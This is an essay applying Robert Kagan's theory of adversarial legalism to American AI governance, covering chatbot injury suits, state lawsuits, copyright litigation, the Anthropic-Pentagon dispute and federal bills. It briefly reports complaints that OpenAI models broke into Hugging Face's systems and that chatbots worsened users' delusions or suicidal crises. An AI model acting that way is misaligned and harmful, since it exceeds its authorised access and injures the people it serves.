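# Robert Kagan's Adversarial Legalism and American AI Governance

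## What Kagan means by adversarial legalism

Adversarial legalism is Robert A. Kagan's term for the American habit of making policy, carrying it out and settling disputes through formal legal contests driven by the parties and their lawyers. Kagan, an emeritus professor of law and political science at the University of California, Berkeley (not the Robert Kagan who comments on American foreign policy), began using the term in articles in the late 1980s. He set out the full theory in *Adversarial Legalism* (2001; second edition 2019). His cases come from harbours, factories, welfare offices and criminal courts, and most predate the debate over artificial intelligence by decades. They are relevant to that debate because Kagan offers a reason why Americans so often leave hazards to the courts that other rich democracies assign to officials.

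Kagan's definition has barely changed, and he says the concept was "born intact". In *Regulation in a Litigious State*, an interview The Regulatory Review published in January 2026, he still defines adversarial legalism as policymaking, policy implementation or dispute resolution through "party-and-lawyer dominated" legal contestation.

Adversarial legalism has two defining features, which Kagan set out in the opening chapter of Kagan and Axelrad's *Regulatory Encounters* (2000), a collection of ten case studies of multinational companies. The first, formal legal contestation, means that competing interests readily invoke legal rights, duties and procedures, backed by penalties, litigation or judicial review. The second, litigant activism, means that the disputing parties, acting mainly through lawyers, assert the claims and gather the evidence. In American courts, lawyers dominate the fact-finding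 and choose the expert witnesses, roles that judges have in Western Europe. Litigant activism is strongest in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony.

The difference is stark in tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when someone wrongfully harms them and includes negligence and product liability. In the 1970s and 1980s, Dutch workers fell ill from asbestos at five to ten times the American rate. Dutch law allowed them to sue their employers, but they brought fewer than ten cases between 1981 and 1991 because a public programme compensated them. Americans had filed about 200,000 asbestos claims by 1992. A study of corporate governance in five countries also found that only the United States had the class action, a single lawsuit that decides the similar claims of many people.

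Kagan also applies the term outside lawsuits. An agency practises adversarial legalism when it writes detailed rules, punishes each breach and expects to face the other side's lawyers, even if no dispute reaches a judge. Most American disputes end in a settlement, partly because legal fights are so expensive and frightening.

### The four types

Kagan derives the concept of adversarial legalism from a table he adapted from the work of two legal scholars, Mirjan Damaška and Jerry Mashaw. He regards the table as among the most important things in the book. *The Organization of Administrative Justice Systems* (Kagan 2006) explains the table's two axes. The first is formality, the degree to which written rules bind both the decision and the procedure for reaching it. At the informal end, officials have discretion. The second is control over the process. At the hierarchical end, a fairly insulated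 official runs it, and at the participatory end, the people affected by the decision can argue their case and change the result.

| | Informal | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| **Hierarchical** | Expert or political judgment | Bureaucratic legalism |
| **Participatory** | Negotiation or mediation | Adversarial legalism |

In many Western European countries, a panel of government-appointed physicians uses professional judgment to decide who qualifies for certain disability benefits, which is an example of expert judgment. Bureaucratic legalism also leaves officials in charge but binds them to detailed, uniform rules. The sociologist Max Weber described this kind of administration, and tax offices aim for it. In mediation, an official brokers a settlement between the parties, such as an employer and a worker complaining of discrimination. Adversarial legalism combines formal rules with weak hierarchy,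 and the American civil trial is the standard example.

Kagan calls these ideal types, and real agencies mix them. In the American Social Security disability programme, officials first apply detailed rules to a paper file, which is bureaucratic legalism. On appeal, the applicant appears in person, often with a lawyer. Programmes also change type over time. California set up its workers' compensation scheme to pay injured employees without legal conflict, but years of pressure from claimants' lawyers made it intensely adversarial.

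The table's categories also differ from the more familiar distinction between ex-ante regulation and ex-post liability. Ex-ante regulation imposes duties that a company must meet before it sells or uses a product, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Ex-post liability makes the company pay, or face another sanction, after harm has occurred. Adversarial legalism is not the same as liability, and bureaucratic legalism is not the same as advance rules, because officials can enforce advance rules in a thoroughly adversarial way and a benefits office can compensate accident victims with almost no involvement from lawyers.

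### Why the United States ended up with it

Kagan argues that as the rich democracies grew wealthier and more technically capable, their citizens stopped treating injury, pollution and discrimination as fate and began to expect governments to prevent them. The legal historian Lawrence Friedman called this the expectation of "total justice". Western European countries and Japan could meet it through strong ministries, social insurance and bargaining with organised business. Americans wanted the same protection, but they distrusted concentrated power in both government and business, and their constitution divided governmental power by design.

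Both pressures shaped the wave of ambitious environmental, consumer and anti-discrimination laws that Congress passed between 1964 and 1972. Supporters of regulation feared that industry would capture the new agencies, while business feared officials hostile to capitalism, and legal rights gave each side some protection against the other. So Congress wrote long, prescriptive statutes, divided authority among many agencies and gave both sides wider rights to appeal to judges. It often added a private right of action, which lets private persons as well as officials sue to enforce a statute.

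Divided government strengthens the motive. A legislative majority that faces a president of the other party has to worry that a hostile appointee will run the agency, now or later, so it turns to lawyers and judges to enforce its wishes. New governments in Western Europe do not routinely replace all their top officials with partisans, so legislators there have less need for this protection. Federalism adds more agencies and courts, unless Congress uses preemption to displace state law with federal law. Thomas Burke and Jeb Barnes, political scientists who have built on Kagan's work, observe in The Regulatory Review's *Kagan the Explorer* that lawsuits also look like "government on the cheap" because they let politicians tackle a social problem without visibly enlarging the state.

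Some of the best evidence for this account comes from differences inside the United States. A case study in Kagan and Axelrad follows a single waste company seeking permission for landfills in several places. In California it needed permits, certificates or agreements from sixteen local, regional and state agencies. It fought three extended lawsuits and spent $15 million on legal services over more than ten years. In Pennsylvania, where one state agency issued the main permit and coordinated the rest, the company faced no lawsuits and spent $1.45 million. In England its legal bill was about $137,000. Companies also found two programmes that Washington runs centrally, the licensing of genetically engineered medicines and the review of new chemicals, about as efficient as their foreign counterparts or better. Fragmented authority explains the tenfold gap between the two states more easily than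 a general American distrust of government does, although one company's landfills are a small sample.

### One manufacturer in two countries

The collection's study of factory waste shows the American style in detail. Kazumasu Aoki and John Cioffi compared the Japanese and American plants of PREMCO, their name for a maker of precision metal parts. The plants produced similar kinds and amounts of waste, much of it oil and solvents.

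In the United States, the plants came under the notoriously detailed Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976. Under the state's version, workers had to move hazardous waste from shop-floor containers to a storage area every shift or every twelve hours, or else meet further requirements on labels, seals and placement. The state classed waste oil as hazardous, so much of the production line fell under the rule. In October 1992, inspectors found violations at a plant that was two weeks from closing. The following April, they found similar violations at the company's two remaining plants, took this as a sign of defiance or disorder, and began to count each lapse four or five times, first under the twelve-hour rule and then for the label, the seal and the storage. They issued roughly 150 citations, two-thirds of them from that one rule.

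The company fixed all the violations, and in March 1994 the state issued notices of compliance. In May the state demanded $495,000, then the largest fine under the act in its history. Lawyers haggled for six months. The company paid $100,000 in cash and $10,000 to a local environmental group, and it undertook $185,000 of pollution controls that the act did not require. Its lawyers cost more than $50,000, far more than correcting the violations had. The agency's enforcement chief later apologised privately for the harshness.

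Japanese law required PREMCO to keep waste from scattering, leaking or smelling, and left the method largely to the factory. Officials relied on "administrative guidance", informal instructions that they seldom backed with formal action. In 1990 they used it 629 times under the waste law, issued 70 administrative orders and prosecuted once. PREMCO's Japanese operations had never paid a regulatory fine. When local officials suggested monitoring the groundwater, which they had no legal basis to require, the plant dug four wells at its own considerable expense. Aoki and Cioffi judged its waste practices at least as good as those of the American plants.

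It is unclear how much of this difference the law explains. The Japanese plant was highly profitable and exported to customers who asked about its environmental record, whereas the American plants were at best marginally profitable. PREMCO officials conceded that Japan's environmental law would have been relatively ineffective without trade pressure. The company had also steered the researchers towards waste because its air-pollution programme gave it no trouble, and the clean-air division in the same American state got on well with industry. Elsewhere in Japan, the cooperative system had concealed serious contamination. The American method, though antagonistic, got the company to comply and hire a full-time environmental manager. The study is strong evidence that the two systems differ in style and expense, but much weaker evidence that the gentler style protects the public equally well.

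### Costs, benefits and the 2026 interview

Kagan stresses two problems with adversarial legalism: expense and legal uncertainty. The expense includes lawyers, studies, delay and the paperwork that proves compliance. The uncertainty arises when many bodies share authority and skilled advocates can reopen almost any point, so that nobody can say with confidence what the law requires or when a decision is final.

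Kagan's best-known illustration is the dredging of Oakland harbour, which Burke and Barnes retell in *Abundance liberalism versus adversarial legalism*, an essay for the Niskanen Center, a think tank. Congress authorised the project in 1986 so that larger ships could use the port. Environmental groups, fishing interests and a local water agency challenged one proposed site for dumping the mud after another, first in federal court and then in state court, and a settlement with some of them did not stop the others from suing. The port eventually won approval for a plan that put part of the mud in San Francisco Bay, where it had first proposed to put it, and finished in 1995 after nine years of litigation and delay. By Kagan's account, no proceeding ever established that the disposal plans were environmentally dangerous. Busch, in *Rights Politics and Expertise*, examines the same events but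 weighs the costs of legalism against the benefits of negotiation differently from Kagan.

Kagan acknowledges that adversarial legalism also has considerable benefits. Litigation let the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People attack official racial discrimination when legislatures would not act. It also won disabled children a better education and opened monopolies in telecommunications and finance to competition. Plaintiffs' lawyers uncover evidence of negligence and fraud, which Kagan thinks probably encourages safer technology. In two of the ten case studies, American law, with its adversarial enforcement, apparently protected the public somewhat more than European law did. For instance, the waste company had to install a thicker liner under its American landfills than under its British one.

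When The Regulatory Review asked Kagan in 2026 what role litigation should play in regulation, he answered, "As little as possible," calling it costly, very slow and often infuriating. But he said officials need it against companies that persistently or seriously violate regulations, and that it is essential when an agency issues a rule or order that has no basis in evidence and would do more harm than good. Later in the interview, he added two more exceptions, for building projects planned without regard for their social or environmental effects and for a "heedless or corrupt" administration that tries to repeal valuable protections.

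Those exceptions are wide, because nearly everyone who sues an agency believes it got the evidence wrong, and in the United States a judge usually decides which of them are right. Still, Kagan's position differs from the business campaign against lawsuits. He told the interviewer that most environmental and safety regulation does not seriously impede growth. The political scientist Charles Epp, reviewing the 2001 book, called him almost unique among prominent legal voices in wanting both more government, with more discretion for officials, and fewer chances to challenge those officials in court.

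### The critics

The most thorough challenge came from Herbert Kritzer, then at the University of Wisconsin. In *American Adversarialism*, Kritzer (2004) accepts the concept as useful. He also agrees that American regulation is more adversarial than regulation elsewhere, and thinks Kagan's comparative research on this point is solid, but he disputes much of the argument Kagan builds on the concept.

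Kagan argued that adversarial legalism intensified sharply after about 1960 and that trials used to be far shorter. Kritzer found that the median federal trial lasted one day in 1960 and two days in 2000. Trials of twenty days or more rose from 0.4 to 0.7 per cent of the total. The number of federal civil trials fell from 5,802 in 1962 to 4,569 in 2002, even as the courts disposed of several times as many cases. Appeals to the federal circuit courts soared from 3,899 in 1960 to 57,464 in 2001, but so did the activity that gives rise to disputes. For example, the New York Stock Exchange traded just under 3 million shares a day in 1958 and 1.4 billion in 2002, so a rise in securities lawsuits need not mean that Americans had become more combative.

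These figures seriously weaken the claim of a sharp rise. Kagan's theory can still hold without that claim, because it mainly compares the United States with other countries, and a country can be unusually adversarial for a very long time. Trial counts are also a rough measure of what Kagan describes. They would not include PREMCO's dispute with the state, which ended in a settlement between lawyers.

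Kritzer's second objection is to Kagan's account of what causes adversarial legalism. Canada and Germany are also federations, and distrust of government is common elsewhere: in a 2002 European survey, only 30 per cent of respondents in France trusted their government, and the figure was below half in eleven countries. Kritzer suspects that an old faith in law and legal institutions sets Americans apart, and he complains that Kagan never says which conditions are necessary and which are sufficient. Kagan would presumably reply that the combination matters, as Kritzer half concedes. Kritzer cites federalism in some countries and distrust in others, but he does not identify one that combines both with an American-style separation of powers and still keeps its disputes out of court. His objection therefore limits the theory without overturning it, because the proposed causes remain plausible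 but nobody has shown how much each contributes.

Kagan's verdict that the costs outweigh the benefits has a more serious problem. Kritzer thinks the book reads like a legal brief. Kagan credited Wisconsin with cutting the cost of disputes over workers' injuries by moving many cases to a simpler way of assessing disability. But the study he relied on compared two methods that had long existed side by side, rather than examining any such change, and the simpler method handled the easier cases. Kagan also noted that 40 to 50 per cent of the money spent on American injury lawsuits goes on the process itself, and compared this with the overheads of entire compensation systems abroad. Only about a fifth of Americans who take steps towards a tort claim ever file suit, so the comparison is biased against the American system.

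Kagan and Axelrad's own evidence is also incomplete on this point. Kagan calls its findings on public benefit tentative, and the companies studied were large ones with reputations to protect. Results for such companies may not hold for smaller ones. In a study Kagan cites on workplace safety in the car industry, Japan, where inspectors were lenient, had a better safety record than America in big assembly plants but a worse one among small parts suppliers. There is good evidence that Americans pay more for their legal style, but not that they get nothing extra for the money.

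Burke and Barnes are more sympathetic to the theory. They write in *Kagan the Explorer* that American law offers too much in principle, with endless rights to contest a prosecution, a dismissal or an injury. But it often delivers too little in practice, because most criminal defendants give up those rights and take a plea bargain, and most people with a grievance "lump it". This qualifies the picture of a society overwhelmed by lawsuits, and it strengthens one of Kagan's own complaints, that the system fails would-be plaintiffs who cannot afford to use it.

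Burke and Barnes also worry that people, sometimes including Kagan himself, use "adversarial legalism" as shorthand for everything wrong with American law. They prefer to treat it as a structure of authority that empowers some actors and disempowers others, rather than as a disease with symptoms. This approach changes only the theory's tone, and it helps explain why the arrangement lasts. In their Niskanen Center essay, they argue that lawsuits persist because they displace expert, bureaucratic and political authority, which Americans distrust. Anyone who wants fewer lawsuits has to find another decision-maker whom the losing side will accept. Burke and Barnes identify only a few such "islands" in American government, including the National Transportation Safety Board when it explains aircraft crashes and the Federal Reserve when it sets interest rates.

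## Will American AI rules come from the courts?

Jamison and Chelle (2026) give the clearest statement of the prediction that American AI rules will come from the courts. In *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, they argue that judges and juries are defining responsible AI use case by case, while European lawmakers write detailed rules and Congress has yet to act. The chief judge of the federal trial court for Northern California has also asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave the courts to work out how to regulate AI, according to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*.

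Jamison and Chelle do not cite Kagan, and Kagan does not appear to have written about AI. His theory nevertheless offers a reason to expect what they describe. In his terms, the prediction needs four premises:

1. Americans demand protection from the harms of AI.
2. Congress and the federal agencies supply little of it.
3. Courts are open to people who say AI has harmed them.
4. Lawsuits change what AI developers do.

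Many lawsuits alone would not prove the prediction right, as two of Jamison and Chelle's examples show. In one, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup over hiring software that screened out older applicants. The company settled, so no judge set a rule for other employers. In the other, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI over false statements that ChatGPT had produced.

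### Public demand and congressional inaction

Many Americans want protection from AI. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 58 per cent of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 per cent worried more that it would go too far. But the question was about regulation, and people who want more of it may have in mind government inspections rather than lawsuits.

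Congress has met little of this demand. It has passed a narrow law against sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, but no general law on AI safety or liability.

When Congress does legislate, it has to choose who will enforce the law. Sean Farhang, a political scientist and legal scholar at Berkeley, explains that choice in *The Litigation State* (2010). Legislators can give the job to an agency run by the president's appointees, or they can write a private right of action into the statute, which lets people sue violators themselves. People have little reason to sue if a case costs more than it brings in, so Congress often adds incentives, such as making the losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyers or multiplying the damages. Farhang found that Congress used these incentives more often when its majority and the president belonged to different parties.

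Farhang's leading example is the job-discrimination provisions of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Liberals wanted an agency that could issue binding orders to employers, but they needed Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster. Those Republicans preferred a weak agency, private lawsuits and legal fees for plaintiffs who won. Reliance on private enforcement in this field therefore began partly as a concession to conservatives.

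Farhang's explanation fits proposed AI statutes better than it fits the lawsuits already filed. Most of the injury suits against chatbot companies rest on state tort law, which does not depend on Congress. People can therefore bring these suits even if legislators do nothing, whether or not the legislators intended that result.

### Are the courts open?

Plaintiffs' most important early success was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A Florida mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the central holding, that the app is a product for strict liability insofar as the claims concern defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app."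 Plaintiffs do not have to prove carelessness under strict liability.

The distinction between design and expression lets a plaintiff challenge how a chatbot works without asking the court to punish particular statements. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) lists the features at issue as defaults, reinforcement loops and missing safeguards. The judge also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. But this was one trial judge's ruling on whether the case could go forward, and it does not bind other courts. Character.AI and Google, its co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and several similar suits on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court will review the holding.

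Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, is less settled. It covers information from "another information content provider", as quoted in Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. A chatbot company has trouble claiming this protection because its own system composes the reply. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* reports that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots, while *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from the legal newsletter theinnovationattorney, treats the question as undecided. The second view seems safer, because the ruling in *Garcia* rested on product law and free speech, not Section 230, and plaintiffs who sue over defective design are trying to avoid the question.

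Claims against OpenAI have multiplied. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Fortune (2025) reported that the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified the paranoid delusions of the son who killed her. Families of people shot at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven federal suits in April 2026. According to Michigan Public (2026), they allege that OpenAI failed to report the shooter to the authorities after flagging her account for "gun violence activity and planning."

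In February 2026 a California court brought twelve of the cases together in San Francisco (National Law Review). *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) lists five of the eight cases discussed in the motion for coordination as wrongful-death claims, over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The court's order covers suits filed in both Los Angeles and San Francisco (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

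Coordination has not put every case before one judge. OpenAI asked a federal court to halt a murder-suicide case in favour of the state proceedings, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused. According to the Daily Journal, one of his reasons was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and the risk that users will hurt others may differ from the risk that they will hurt themselves. Two court systems will therefore consider overlapping facts and may reach different answers, which is an example of the fragmented authority Kagan describes.

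State governments have also sued. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten claims: four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Eight more state attorneys general, seven Republicans and a Democrat, sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight share outside lawyers and that large parts of their complaints are identical. But they filed separately, so nine state courts now have similar claims before them.

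The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely advertising its products as safe. Under this theory, they largely avoid having to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which may be the hardest part of a family's case. The theory also extends beyond chatbots. The complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

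No chatbot injury case appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December, describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible. The closest precedents come from social media. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction, and Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge let the award stand. The verdict helps the chatbot plaintiffs because her lawyers, like theirs, sued over the product's design, but a jury in a chatbot case will hear different evidence about what caused the harm.

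Plaintiffs can therefore bring cases and keep them in court, but nobody yet knows whether they can win. Some law is nonetheless emerging at the appellate level. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that when an AI agent enters a computer system, a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking statute. Techdirt points out that the hard part is deciding which person that is.

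### Have lawsuits changed the products?

Companies have changed their chatbots since the suits began. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) noted that on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocked content and how easily users could reach emergency services. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, while still defending against *Garcia* and other cases.

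The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but they were not the only pressure. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into chatbots and children, a warning letter from state attorneys general and a Senate bill, all within a few months. California also enacted a law on companion chatbots that October. A company facing all this would have had reason to protect teenagers even if no family had sued.

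The changes also concern a particular kind of harm, in which an identifiable person is injured and a jury can read the transcript. There is much less evidence that injury suits have affected how developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks. That may change, since the October complaints accuse OpenAI of rushing out models without enough safety testing. For now, the evidence that lawsuits change developers' conduct is moderately good for consumer chatbots and weak for the rest of AI.

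### Governments in court

Officials also use the courts against each other. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal law overrides them.

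The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider steps that could override state rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has opposed every federal preemption move since then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) gives the group's position in its headline. EPIC's claim is well supported for the president but more debatable for agencies, because an agency can displace state law when it acts within powers that Congress has given it. The dispute is therefore about whether any existing statute gives these agencies such power over AI, which judges would have to decide.

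AI companies also sue the government. Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", and the company refused. Hegseth then declared Claude a supply chain risk, and a Pentagon official ordered its removal within 180 days, according to the court record summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

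Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws to label it a supply chain risk, and the results conflict. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" for the company's views (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised military work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work, and Anthropic said it was considering further review (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

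The litigation is thoroughly adversarial, but it only partly supports the prediction. The appeals court decided that the Pentagon had enough reason for its own choice, but it did not decide what limits a military AI system should have.

### Rules that officials made without the courts

The executive branch, without involving a judge, made the most forceful American intervention in the release of AI models in 2026. In June Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and that disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6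 at the government's request. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the outcome a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System" in its title.

This is hard to reconcile with the premise that federal officials provide little protection. Commerce took two models off the market for 19 days, whereas by December the Raines had waited more than 15 months for a trial. The department could act with so little fear of lawsuits partly because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging an agency in court.

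The episode counts more against the prediction than against Kagan's theory. He attributes adversarial legalism to fragmented authority, and national security is one of the fields where American authority is most concentrated. In Kagan and Axelrad's case studies, the centrally run programmes for medicines and chemicals were also less contentious than the others. A forecast for AI based on his theory should therefore have made an exception for national security.

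States have also set duties in advance for the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which addresses catastrophic risk, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Public officials enforce both laws. California relies partly on private lawsuits to address injuries to individual users. Its companion-chatbot law, passed the same year as the transparency act, lets an injured person sue for damages and legal fees.

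### What the federal bills would do

The bills in Congress divide in a similar way. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In exchange, the leading laboratories would face audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes opposition from unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats.

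Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. In a summary quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors say the bill would set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules. That suggests it would preempt state law. None of the duties the summary lists depends on private lawsuits.

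Senate negotiators have discussed going further. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would override state AI laws, let the government block the release of an unsafe model, and impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophes. A duty of care is familiar in tort law, but an agency can enforce one too. The draft's effect on private lawsuits would depend on who could enforce the duty and whether "state AI laws" included state tort law. Many federal safety statutes displace state regulations but still let injured people sue.

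Other proposals would expand litigation. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would apply product liability law to AI systems, let victims sue developers in federal court and leave states free to adopt stronger protections. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has since proposed a draft with a similar aim. Senators of both parties have also called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

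Revisions to the FRONTIER Act and an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, followed on 19 November 2026. Control of Congress changes in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse. Farhang's work suggests that a new majority facing a president of the other party will want private rights of action more than the old one did. Any bill it passed would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

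### Five actions in Kagan's table

Kagan's two axes, formality and control over the process, make it possible to compare these events directly.

| Action | Who controls the process | Formality | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Raines' suit against OpenAI | The parties and their lawyers | High | Adversarial legalism |
| Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon | The parties and their lawyers | High | Adversarial legalism |
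| California's safety-framework and reporting duties | State officials | High | Bureaucratic legalism |
| The voluntary framework for access before release | Officials and companies together | Low | Negotiation |
| The export-control order against Anthropic | Federal officials | Low | Expert or political judgment |

The first two rows fit the prediction, but it does not explain the last. The placement of the voluntary framework is the most doubtful. If companies believe that Commerce will use export controls against anyone who refuses, they are hardly negotiating, and the framework belongs under political judgment. California's law could also be reclassified, since a developer that disputed a penalty would bring in its lawyers.

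Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began as a negotiation over contract terms, became a political judgment when Hegseth made his designation, and turned into adversarial legalism when the company sued. The export-control order was less likely to lead to a lawsuit because Congress had largely ruled out the usual way of challenging such orders in court. The Senate draft would let a company challenge a future order blocking its model in federal court.

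## How well lawsuits govern AI

Courts could end up making many of America's AI rules, but they may make them badly. A good regulator settles questions while the answers still matter, tells companies what the law requires, costs less than the harm it prevents and deters dangerous conduct. The copyright suits against AI developers are better evidence of courts' speed and clarity than the chatbot injury suits, because the copyright suits started earlier and have produced more rulings.

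### Speed

In *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues that courts are too slow to govern AI. His main example is whether developers may train models on copyrighted work without permission. The answer depends on fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's consent. The question was already obvious when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but it was still open in May 2026, by which time plaintiffs had filed 105 copyright suits against AI companies. *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026), from the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which keeps the tally, shows 138 suits by 29 August. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight more in November.

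The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. When Wilf-Townsend wrote, the docket (the court's list of filings) had more than 1,300 entries, many about access to evidence such as training data and records of millions of users' conversations. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) links to filings numbered as high as 2,462. The two figures may come from different dockets, because the courts have combined the case with about a dozen others. In September the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule on fair use without a trial. The last briefs were due on 6 November, with oral argument to follow (Albanese, 2026, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*). The losing side will almost certainly appeal.

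Courts can act quickly, and Wilf-Townsend notes that a federal judge did so in granting Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, against the Pentagon's supply chain label. But to get such an order, a plaintiff must generally show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm, which is difficult when the legal question is new.

Wilf-Townsend also argues that delay affects who wins. While a case is pending, companies invest on the assumption that training is lawful. He calculates that the combined 2026 AI spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would rank 25th among national economies, between Sweden and Argentina. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $4 billion in mid-2025 to nearly $20 billion by the end of March 2026. Fair use leaves judges enough discretion to write a plausible opinion for either side, so he expects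 them to avoid a ruling that could cripple a large industry.

Since he wrote, an appeals court has ruled against an AI company. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued the start-up ROSS Intelligence in 2020. A ROSS contractor had used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points by Westlaw's editors, to write training material for ROSS's rival search engine. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, decided in September 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held for the court that ROSS's use of the headnotes was not fair use, because the company wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used them for a very similar purpose.

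The ROSS case is only weak evidence against Wilf-Townsend's argument. ROSS's system returned passages from existing judicial opinions and generated no text. ROSS had also closed in early 2021, saying that the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. The judges could rule against it without endangering a large investment.

*Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors, fits Kagan's argument less well. In 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, and that companies expecting to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from their models would find a way to pay the authors. The sums at stake evidently did not deter him from this view. But he ruled for Meta because the authors' lawyers had offered too little evidence, so his opinion did not require the industry to pay anything.

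Delay can also help plaintiffs. While the suits are pending, some publishers are selling licences for AI training, and each deal supports the plaintiffs' claim that developers could have paid. A judge who rejects fair use can award damages without ordering a company to destroy its model.

Judge Stein's decision will be a better test. The Justice Department urged him in September to find that training is fair use. If he rules against OpenAI anyway, with this much money at stake, the argument about delay will look much weaker. A ruling for OpenAI would prove little, since the company may be right about the law.

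### Clarity

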